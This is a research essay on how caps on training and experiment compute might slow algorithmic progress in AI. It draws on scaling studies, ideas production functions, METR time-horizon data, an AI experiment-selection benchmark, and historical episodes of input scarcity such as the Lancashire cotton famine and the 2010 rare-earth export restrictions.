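The finding that the transformer's lead grows with compute is fairly solid within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The estimated total gain of 3,360-fold is much less solid. Their largest transformer had about 29 million parameters, and they extrapolate to a budget more than 10,000 times that of their largest experiments. The total also depends heavily on a gap of 0.026 between two exponents. When they make the gap 25% smaller or larger, while holding the curve to its measured value at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations still account for most of the gain in both cases.

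The comparison may also underestimate the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Adding a second layer made their LSTM's results worse, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search for settings might narrow the gap with transformers.

Data is a more serious omission. The 88% is a share of the innovations in the reconstruction, which do not include better data. Patel and Han found that data improvements between 2019 and 2025 gave a 12.0-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP, compared with 3.7-fold for improvements in model recipes. If the full twelvefold gain carried over to 2023 compute budgets, including it would lower the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 68%.

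The gain from better data probably would not carry over in full to larger models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because large ones can also learn from mediocre text. Gundlach's rough comparison of the original GPT-2 models with later replications fits this. The smallest replication needed about a tenth of the original's training data, while the largest needed a quarter to a third. The replications also used their data differently, so better text does not explain the whole reduction. But if data selection helps more at small scale, a compute cap would preserve these gains, and research on data would be a sensible focus for capped laboratories.

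Gundlach and colleagues also mostly leave out the stages after pretraining. One estimate they cite is that moving to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to using ten times the pretraining compute. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale, since a model has to succeed sometimes before rewards can reinforce its successes, but knows of no conclusive evidence for this. The study by Gundlach and colleagues also covers innovations only through 2023, and they acknowledge that researchers have since improved both reinforcement learning and the recipes for scaling up models.

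The 22,000-fold estimate that the reconstruction tries to explain also has a problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to its assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. Their methods clearly differ, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute developers need for the same capability varies by up to 61-fold, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from improvements that they share.

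Laboratories presumably decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes some of the effect of those methods to the data and understates algorithmic progress. If better methods let a laboratory use less data, the formula overstates it. Whitfill thinks either is possible. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year is estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second, although he warns against taking the exact sizes seriously.

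He does find one clue that the 2024 estimate is too high. Controlled experiments give an exponent of about 0.37 for how loss responds to data, while the 2024 study's fit gives about 0.04. The study divides the effect of time by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. The correction divides the logarithm of the gain by nine. Applied to the whole estimate, it would reduce the 22,000-fold gain over the entire period to 22,000^(1/9), or about threefold.

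That can't be right, because Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain directly in very small models. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. A smaller correction is still plausible. The true total might be well below 22,000, so it isn't very reassuring that the reconstruction comes within a factor of 6.5 of that figure.

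### Choosing a rate for a particular limit

These estimates answer different questions, and averaging them would not produce a better answer to any one of them.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining from 2012 to 2023, with budgets growing | About 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations over the same period, with budgets growing | 2.1-fold |
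| Gundlach and colleagues | Progress over the same period at 10^16 FLOP | About 1.3-fold |
| Gundlach | A small model with fixed data, 2019 to 2026 | 1.6-fold |
| Patel and Han | Model recipes and data at up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Reaching GPT-2's loss, 2019 to 2026 | About 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across many benchmarks | About 6-fold |
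| Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter | All stages of training | 10-fold (2-fold to 50-fold) |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

If compute is capped for each training run, the small-scale estimates of roughly 1.6-fold to 2.5-fold are the most relevant starting point for pretraining. They may still be wrong for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is 100,000 times the largest budget that Patel and Han used. An estimate of overall progress would also have to include later stages of training, and nobody has measured how fast those improve at a fixed budget.

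Under a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research, a company could still enlarge its biggest runs as its total compute grew. It would keep getting scale-dependent gains, so the estimates made with growing budgets fit this case better. If a limit applied to only one country, the catch-up estimates would become relevant, because that country's laboratories could still learn from stronger foreign models.

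Many forecasts can't make these distinctions. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, multiplies compute by a single measure of algorithmic efficiency, and Epoch acknowledges in the documentation that this ignores how gains vary with scale. If a forecaster caps compute in such a model but leaves the historical rate of efficiency growth unchanged, the forecast will include improvements that the capped laboratories would have needed larger training runs to obtain.

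## Estimating how much a compute cut slows algorithmic research

If the small-scale estimates are right, a laboratory barred from enlarging its training runs could still make them 1.6 to 2.5 times as efficient each year. But those estimates come from years when researchers could run as many experiments as they could pay for. A limit that also reduced the compute available for experiments would presumably slow this progress, and analysts can estimate the slowdown in two ways. They can look up how much compute past innovations took to develop and count how many a cap would have ruled out, or they can take an equation that links experiments to discoveries and enter a smaller amount of compute.

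### What past innovations cost

Barnett drew his 36 innovations from two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their direct predecessors. He picked these models because their developers had published detailed accounts of the training, and he counted the methods those developers used, whether or not other researchers cited them often. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it and added up the operations for every training run the paper reported, including runs in which the researchers removed one component to see what it contributed.

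Many of the experiments used little compute. Those for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 11 hours on a single H100 running at full speed. On the same chip, the experiments for AdamW would take about five hours, those for byte-pair encoding (a way of splitting text into units) two and a half hours, and those for FlashAttention (a faster way of carrying out the transformer's central calculation) a week.

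Nine innovations needed almost no operations, because they carry out the same mathematics faster and a short test is enough to confirm that they work. Any FLOP cap would allow them, and they make up roughly half of the innovations that a cap at GPT-2's training compute would allow. Only about a third of the innovations that required training models would have fit under that cap. A cap of eight H100s would also have excluded about half of the catalogue.

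Researchers have also been using more compute over time. Excluding the nine innovations that needed almost no compute, the FLOP used to develop an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year. At that rate, a typical project uses ten times as much compute after two and a half years, so a fixed cap that would have allowed half of the older innovations could exclude far more than half of the newer ones. Barnett extrapolates to a median of 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028, and he thinks caps at those levels may slow progress.

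But the growth doesn't prove that newer ideas need more compute. Projects with faster hardware also used more operations, and researchers with a large cluster may run bigger experiments than they need to.

The count omits the compute used in failed experiments and later testing at scale, but it also ignores how researchers under a cap would economise, for instance by running their chips for longer. Barnett thinks that even doubling the effective cap would make relatively little difference, because the compute needed for each innovation varies by several orders of magnitude.

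The same reasoning applies to the compute used in failed experiments, which the estimate leaves out. If including it doubled the compute behind each innovation, the result would hardly change. If it multiplied that compute by 50, a cap at GPT-2's level would exclude every innovation that now appears to need more than a fiftieth of the cap. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find the multiplier, which is not in published papers.

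The choice of models also affects which innovations are counted. Five of the 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, partly because developers tend to cite their own work. Methods that closed laboratories kept secret are missing, and some of them may have required much larger experiments.

### An equation for ideas

Economists describe research with an ideas production function, an equation for how quickly discoveries follow from the resources that people put into finding them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard version with experiment compute as the only resource:

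dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the efficiency of the best available algorithms, and dA/dt is how much it improves per year.
- E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments per year.
- λ determines how much additional experiments help. If λ is 1, twice the experiments bring twice the improvement. It is probably lower, because experiments that run at the same time can't learn from one another.
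- β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.
- θ is a constant that sets the scale.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, θ × E^λ / A^β. This rate rises with more experiments and falls as improvements accumulate, because each improvement leaves fewer easy ideas to find.

Suppose that β and λ are both 1 and that a laboratory's experiments add 1 to A each year, starting from 1. If its budget stays the same, A rises to 2, then 3, then 4, so it grows by a factor of 2 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 1.33 in the third. To keep doubling its efficiency every year, the laboratory would have to double its experiments every year.

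The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) stabilizes once A^β grows as fast as E^λ, where E is experiment compute. It then equals λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at recent rates of compute growth, half the gap to this stable rate closes in only months.

Economists measure these growth rates in logarithms, so if a quantity grows fivefold a year, halving its growth rate means it grows √5-fold, or about 2.2-fold, a year. If efficiency had been growing threefold a year alongside it, efficiency's growth rate would also halve, to √3-fold, or about 1.7-fold, a year.

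Under this equation, a one-time cut and a freeze therefore have different effects. If a company loses half its compute once and its compute then grows at the former rate, its algorithmic progress slows temporarily, then returns to its old rate, though the company stays behind where it would have been. If its compute never grows again, its algorithmic progress keeps slowing but never quite stops.

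### Growth in the length of tasks

Whitfill and colleagues use the equation to forecast the time horizon of AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length is the time a human expert needs for the task, so a model with a five-hour time horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

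From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute used for research and training also grew exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which gives:

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. In the ideas equation, growth in algorithmic efficiency is proportional to growth in experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the right-hand side is proportional to that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and its doubling time increases from seven months to 14.

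This works only if ε stays constant as models improve. Whitfill and colleagues tested that with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of different sizes trained with the same algorithms. If ε is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks. Correcting for each model's split of compute between size and data raised this to 95%. However, the line flattened slightly among the largest models, and the researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

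Under OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the model predicts that AI systems would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

Both dates now look late. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured time horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Less than three months after that model's release, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, but with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of difficult tasks. It had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and it later warned that measurements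 above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published an update with longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach one-month tasks in 2027.

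Benchmark tasks are tidier than most real work, so these lengths don't translate directly into weeks of work at a company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

The faster pace also makes it harder to believe that experiment compute is the only resource that matters. If it were, doubling the growth rate of the time horizon would require doubling the growth rate of compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace, and that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration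 to help from AI. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and the estimate is 1.4-fold when METR includes models from other companies.

Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of their equation that includes labour by replacing E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the amount of research labour and α is its weight. In this version, if labour keeps growing while compute stands still, algorithms keep improving at a steady rate that depends on α. The simple halving result holds only if labour growth slows along with compute growth. This is quite plausible for AI labour if a company's total compute is limited, because automated researchers run on the same chips.

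### What happens after a tenfold cut

The estimate that a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower comes from a modified version of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how companies automate AI research. It compares two companies moving between the same two levels of capability. Both have frozen their compute, but one has a tenth as much as the other.

The model has three quantities. T is the number of operations a company's training hardware performs per year. S is the efficiency of its algorithms. E now stands for the company's accumulated effective compute, which represents the capability of its best AI model and grows by T × S per year. An operation performed in 2024 always counts at the efficiency of 2024's algorithms, even after algorithms improve.

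Many other models, including GATE, can't represent a sudden cut well because they multiply the company's total past compute by the efficiency of its current algorithms. If an analyst divides the past compute by ten, the company seems to lose most of the capability it already had, which exaggerates the slowdown. If the analyst leaves the past compute unchanged, each new algorithm appears to improve training runs that ended years ago, and the company hardly seems to need its hardware any more.

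In the modified model, the company keeps its existing AI models after the cut, but capability at first grows ten times more slowly because T is ten times smaller. Algorithms keep improving, so S rises, each remaining operation contributes more, and capability growth partly recovers.

A short derivation gives the eventual slowdown, N. Let k be the cut in compute, r the factor by which research effort falls as a result, and b how fast ideas get harder to find, like β above. When the two companies have reached the same capability, the capped company will have better algorithms, because it needed them to make up for having less hardware. Let q be the ratio of their algorithms' efficiencies at that point.

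1. The growth rate of capability is T × S / E. The capped company has k times less hardware and q times better algorithms, so its capability grows more slowly by a factor N = k/q.
2. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is research effort divided by S^b. The capped company puts in r times less effort, and its next idea is q^b times harder to find, so its algorithms improve more slowly by a factor r × q^b.
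3. Once growth has settled, capability and algorithmic efficiency slow by the same factor, so N = r × q^b.
4. From the first step, q = k/N. Substituting this into the third gives N = r × (k/N)^b, and therefore N^(1+b) = r × k^b.

The slowdown is:

N = (r × k^b)^(1/(1+b))

If a tenfold compute cut reduces research effort by a factor of 2.5 and b is 1, then N is the square root of 25, or 5. The ratio q is 10/5 = 2, so the capped company needs algorithms twice as efficient to reach the same capability.

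The formula also gives sensible results at the extremes. If b is close to zero, ideas hardly get harder to find, and N approaches r. The company can make up for its lost training hardware by finding much better algorithms, so it is held back only by slower research. If b is extremely large, further algorithmic progress is almost impossible, so the two companies have nearly the same algorithms and N approaches the full factor of ten.

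In the example, research effort falls roughly with the 0.4th power of compute, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5. If that power also holds for smaller cuts, the formula gives these slowdowns:

| Cut in compute | Fall in research effort | Slowdown if b = 0.5 | Slowdown if b = 1 | Slowdown if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 4-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.0-fold |
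| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 4.0-fold | 5.0-fold | 6.3-fold |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports estimates by Ho and Whitfill that give some evidence on b. Their central estimates of λ/β, in the notation of the ideas equation, range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. If λ is 1, b lies between about 0.5 and 0.8, and the slowdown from a tenfold cut is between 4.0 and 4.7, somewhat below the published median of six. If λ is smaller, b is smaller too.

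The full simulations draw many values for each parameter and give an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 for the slowdown. With the parameters at their medians, the slowdown ranges from 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable AI is when the cut comes. It drops to about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI fully automates coding. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

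The other important parameter is how strongly research effort depends on experiment compute. The table uses an exponent of 0.4, which comes from a poll of AI researchers. This is a rough estimate, because researchers who have never lost 90% of their compute may not know how much the loss would slow their work.

The model treats all training as a single continuous run, which probably makes its estimate of the slowdown too low. Companies sometimes have to start again from scratch, for instance to use a new design, and this takes a capped company much longer than an uncapped one.

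### How both estimates can be right

If a laboratory runs 100 research projects a year, each small enough to fit under Barnett's caps, and then loses 90% of its compute, each project is still feasible on its own, but the laboratory has enough compute for only ten of them.

If it chose those ten projects at random, its research would slow tenfold. Instead, it would presumably keep the most promising projects and run smaller versions of some others. If research effort falls only 2.5-fold, a tenth of the compute still supports 40% of the research, which assumes that choosing projects well helps quite a lot.

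The rest of the sixfold slowdown comes mostly from training on less hardware, rather than from limits on what researchers can discover. A new algorithm makes a model more capable only when a company trains with it, and the capped company trains on a tenth of the hardware. Barnett's catalogue follows each innovation only up to the paper that introduced it, so it doesn't include this part of the slowdown.

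For the same reason, six is the wrong figure for the slowdown in algorithmic progress alone. In the example with k = 10 and b = 1, algorithmic progress slows 2.5-fold immediately after the cut. The slowdown is fivefold only when comparing the capped company with an uncapped one of equal capability, because the capped company has used up more of the easy ideas by the time it reaches that capability.

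### Whether researchers can replace compute

Research effort would fall less if a laboratory could replace lost experiments with more thought. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one resource can replace another. Two resources are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case adding more of one eventually stops helping.

Suppose labour and compute start with equal weight in research, and a laboratory loses nine-tenths of its compute. If σ is 2.6, the laboratory could restore its old research output with about two and a half times as much labour. If σ is 1, it would need ten times as much. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour would restore only a fifth of its old output.

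*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They did, and the first version of the model gives a σ of 2.58.

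But companies may have bought that compute because, as the largest models grew, researchers needed larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore counts how many experiments near the size of the largest training run a company can afford. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though individual operations became cheaper. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, no amount of labour can replace a missing experiment.

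Neither result deserves much confidence. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

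The two versions also have different implications for compute limits. In the first, a company that loses compute needs more labour. In the second, the number of near-frontier experiments depends on research compute divided by the compute of the largest training run. A limit that cuts both tenfold leaves this number unchanged, and a cap only on the size of training runs would raise it. Researchers might then learn a lot about the models they could still train, but much less about larger ones.

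METR's findings at Anthropic count against the most extreme complementarity, in which extra AI labour would have achieved nothing without extra experiments. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. A company adding AI researchers while it has plenty of compute is also in a very different position from one trying to replace compute it has lost.

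### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides more direct evidence on substitution by testing how efficiently AI models use experiment compute. The model under test receives a research problem, proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every attempt, writes and runs the code, so that the tested model's programming skill doesn't influence the result. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on a single H100.

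The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and gave them the same budget and coding model. They compared models with the best human attempt on each task. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 40, it has a compute multiplier of 2.

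Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the recent rate continued for ten months, the multiplier would rise about tenfold, enough in theory to offset a tenfold cut in experiment compute.

In practice it would offset less. Experiments in the test run one after another, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip, not working equally fast with half the chips. The 40 hours also exclude the compute used to run the AI researcher, which would count toward a limit on a company's total compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and the total cost rose by 53%. The interval for that factor is 0.86 to 2.18, so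 the extra thinking may not have helped.

The tasks also gave the models an unusually clear measure of success. On four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method, which would often be hidden in real research, and the multipliers of the two models tested fell by roughly half. With so few tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. Unlike the best human experts, the models also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a small improvement was just noise.

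Even a perfect score would leave the slowdown factor unchanged if a company without a cap could use the same AI researchers. If they doubled the speed of research at both companies, a step that would have taken the uncapped company one year would take six months, and the capped company would need three years instead of six. The capped company would still be six times slower, but the cap would delay it by two and a half years instead of five, which matters a great deal to a government that wants time to prepare. The factor would shrink only if scarce compute led the capped company to choose its experiments better than its rival does.

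The effects on absolute speed could be large. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, the share of simulations in which better choice of experiments alone could keep making research faster rose from 51% to 88%. They assume that skill on a single chip carries over to research on the scale of a leading company, and they call these calculations "naive extrapolations, not forecasts".

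### The case for cheap trial and error

Many of the field's best ideas came from experiments on modest hardware, which is an objection to production functions, since they make discovery depend heavily on the size of the compute budget. A company with 100,000 H100s that lost 99% of them would still have 1,000, enough to repeat the transformer's published experiments about 790,000 times a year if the chips ran at full speed. It would probably run out of good ideas to test long before it ran out of chips for tests that small.

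*TasteVal* gives some support to this picture of research as tinkering. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None of these, nor any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts, contained a structural component that was missing from the existing literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either. Of those, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. A laboratory with capped compute could do plenty of this kind of work.

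But trial and error can use a lot of compute even when each trial uses little. If a hundred failures, each as large as the published experiments, had preceded the transformer, the whole search would have taken about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Under Barnett's example of a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, the published experiments alone would use 4% of one month's budget, while the whole search would use four months' worth. A laboratory that depends on lucky finds needs many attempts, and a cut in total compute reduces how many it can make.

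Researchers who can run only small trials may also discard methods that outperform others only at large scale. This matters less if the cap applies to everyone, since nobody could then use those methods at that scale. A capped company whose rivals have no cap is hurt much more, because the rivals can find out which of the discarded ideas were good.

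## What economic history shows when an input becomes scarce

Supporters of compute limits expect that a company's researchers would start looking for different things if they had less compute. An ideas production function can't be used to test this, because it only estimates how much research the company could do. Economists have studied the question in other industries that suddenly lost access to an important input, such as British cotton mills in the 1860s and manufacturers that needed rare earths in 2010.

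A burst of invention during a shortage doesn't prove that the shortage helped the industry. Inventors may have changed what they work on without inventing more overall. Even if they did invent more, the gains may not have made up for the harm to people who use the scarce input. There is much better evidence on how shortages affect the direction of invention than on whether they increase total invention or leave users better off.

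### Why scarcity can push invention either way

The idea of induced innovation goes back to the economist John Hicks. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), he argued that a change in relative prices encourages invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". A factor is an input to production, such as labour or fuel.

Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) shows that the effect of scarcity on invention depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs. Inventors work on whatever they expect to be most profitable, and scarcity affects profits in two ways. Goods made with the scarce input become more expensive, so technologies that help produce them are worth more. But less of the input is in use, so the market for those technologies shrinks. The price effect is stronger if σ is below 1, and the market-size effect is stronger if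 σ is above 1.

Suppose that AI companies spend $100 million a year on compute and $100 million on researchers. The supply of compute then halves, while the number of researchers and their pay stay the same, so the price of compute rises by a factor of 2^(1/σ). An inventor has a method that lets companies do the same work with a tenth less compute. The method is worth roughly a tenth of what they spend on compute, or $10 million a year before the shortage.

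| σ | Rise in the price of compute | Spending on compute | Value of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4-fold | $200 million | $20 million |
| 1 | 2-fold | $100 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 1.4-fold | $71 million | $7 million |

If σ is 0.5, companies can't easily replace compute, so they bid up its price and the method doubles in value. If σ is 2, they rely more on researchers, and the inventor might earn more from tools that make researchers more productive.

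Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ for AI research, 2.58 and roughly zero, fall on opposite sides of 1. At 2.58, the method would be worth about $6.5 million, but near zero its value would rise far above $20 million. We therefore can't tell from the theory alone whether a compute shortage would make AI researchers try harder to save compute.

### Which way inventors turned

In 1860, Britain got 77% of its raw cotton from the American South and 17% from India. When the Civil War began in 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, and by 1862 India supplied 74% of Britain's cotton imports. Indian cotton was dirtier than American cotton, and existing machines struggled to remove its small seeds without damaging the fibres.

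Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, counted British patents from 1855 to 1876 for three types of machine that dealt with these problems: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibres; and carding devices that remove dirt. During the war, patents for these machines rose about 3.5-fold relative to patents for 19 other types of machinery for preparing and spinning cotton. Among patents that their owners paid to renew after three years, a sign that they were valuable, the rise was about sixfold, although that estimate is less certain.

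The result rests on only three types of machine, so it might have been a coincidence. To check, Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three types out of the 22, and almost none showed as large a rise.

These inventors were mainly trying to make Indian cotton easier to use, rather than to save American cotton, the scarce input. The theory predicts this when σ is above 1. Estimates of σ for the two cottons range from 1.96 to more than 5.5, though the higher one is imprecise. Hanlon also considers another explanation, that machine makers learned by doing as they produced more equipment for Indian cotton.

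After China restricted exports of rare earths in 2010, manufacturers tried to use less of them. These 17 elements go into magnets, batteries and catalysts, usually in small amounts, and China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010, China cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. Prices rose between 10-fold and 45-fold.

*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) scored manufacturing industries by how much they needed rare earths and how hard these were to replace. It then used a language model to identify patents for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage had 7.4% more of these patents after 2010, compared with less exposed industries in the same region. In China, where manufacturers still had plenty of rare earths,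 the effect was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This also fits the theory, since Alfaro and colleagues estimate that σ between rare earths and labour is below 1 in eight of 12 manufacturing industries. But they infer σ from how patenting responded to prices, so the estimates aren't independent evidence that a low σ caused the response.

Energy prices rose less sharply than rare-earth prices, but for much longer. *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1999) uses data on 1,425 models of air conditioners and gas water heaters, mostly from Sears catalogues between 1958 and 1993. It uses changes in prices over time to estimate how efficient the appliances would have become if energy had stayed at its 1973 price, since it has no comparison group that escaped the price rises. Higher prices accounted for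 28% of the efficiency gain in room air conditioners, 27% in central air conditioners and 46% in water heaters.

Part of this came from manufacturers offering more of the efficient designs they already knew how to make, rather than from invention. When Newell and colleagues looked only at what was technically possible, they found that higher energy prices had shifted progress towards saving energy in room air conditioners and probably in central ones, but not in water heaters. Saving energy was especially expensive in water heaters, where a 10% cut in energy use added about 40% to the cost of the appliance in 1975, compared with 4% for a room air conditioner.

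A compute limit could have the same two effects. A laboratory that adopts a known method it had ignored becomes more efficient immediately, but this adds no new methods, and the laboratory can do it only once.

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, found that US patents from 1970 to 1994 responded in the same direction. Higher energy prices and a better base of earlier inventions both led to significantly more patenting of energy technologies. Popp's 1999 draft measures each technology's patents as a share of all successful non-government American patent applications, so the comparison group is the rest of American invention.

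### How much they invented in total

A rise in one type of invention's share of patents doesn't show that inventors produced more overall. If a car company moves its engineers from powerful engines to economical ones, fuel-saving patents make up a larger share while the total number stays the same.

Newell and colleagues directly tested whether higher energy prices sped up the overall improvement of appliances, counting lower manufacturing costs as well as lower energy use, and found no significant effect. They could not link 43% of the efficiency gain in room air conditioners, or 62% in central ones, to either prices or regulation, so much of the progress would probably have happened anyway.

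Alfaro and colleagues control for each industry's total patents, so their main result is also about the direction of innovation. In their model, innovation moves from other industries into those that depend on rare earths, and total spending on innovation falls slightly. The model matches the size of the patent response only if inventors also hinder one another, perhaps because their number is limited.

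The cotton case offers the best evidence of a net increase in invention. Patents for preparing and spinning cotton rose overall during the war, while patents for weaving and finishing, and in the rest of the economy, did not. Other fields may still have lost inventors to cotton machinery, but Hanlon did not set out to measure this.

That increase was also brief. The three types of machine made up 4–6% of the patents in the comparison before the war and more than 15% during it, but only 6% by 1867. This is roughly what one would expect, since American cotton was returning to the market by then.

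The energy case gives less reason to expect that a long compute limit would produce lasting growth in efficiency research. Energy prices kept rising until 1981, but patenting in most of the technologies that Popp studied peaked in the late 1970s. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, since inventors had already found the easier improvements. The parameter β in the ideas equation represents the same process. If a compute limit lasted a decade, a burst of efficiency research might fade after a few years, even if compute stayed just as scarce.

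### Whether users ended up better off

Output at British mills fell by as much as half despite the new machines, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or worked short hours.

The machines helped mills waste less Indian cotton. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of it in 1862, but only 15.5% to 17.9% by 1866–1868. This reduction of 19% to 30% was much smaller than the 3.5-fold rise in patents. Mills wasted only about 10% of their other cotton, most of which was American, so even with the improved machines, they wasted more Indian cotton than the American cotton it replaced.

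Sellers of Indian cotton probably got some of the benefit too. Its price relative to American cotton fell early in the war, then returned to its pre-war level in 1863, even though Indian cotton had become much more plentiful. Acemoglu's theory predicts such a rebound when σ is above 2, because the new technology increases demand for the plentiful input. Few inventions targeted Brazilian or Egyptian cotton, which mostly stayed cheap relative to American cotton.

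Figures from Newell and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how far efficiency gains offset higher energy prices for appliances. Between 1973 and 1993, the price of electricity rose 24% relative to the cost of making air conditioners, which made room air conditioners about 8% more efficient than they would otherwise have been. The same amount of cooling still cost about 15% more in electricity than it would have without the price rise. The price of gas rose 69% but made water heaters only about 5% more efficient, so heating the same amount of water cost about 60% more in gas.

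In the rare-earth case, exports from the more exposed industries outside China grew faster after 2010 than exports from less exposed ones, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure. Both groups could still have done worse than they would have without the restrictions, so this doesn't show that the restrictions helped exports overall.

To estimate the absolute effect, Alfaro and colleagues used their model to compare a world in which inventors respond to the shortage with one in which technology stays fixed:

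| Region | Fall in consumption with induced innovation | Fall with fixed technology |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.021% | 0.076% |
| Japan | 0.012% | 0.047% |
| United States | 0.009% | 0.039% |

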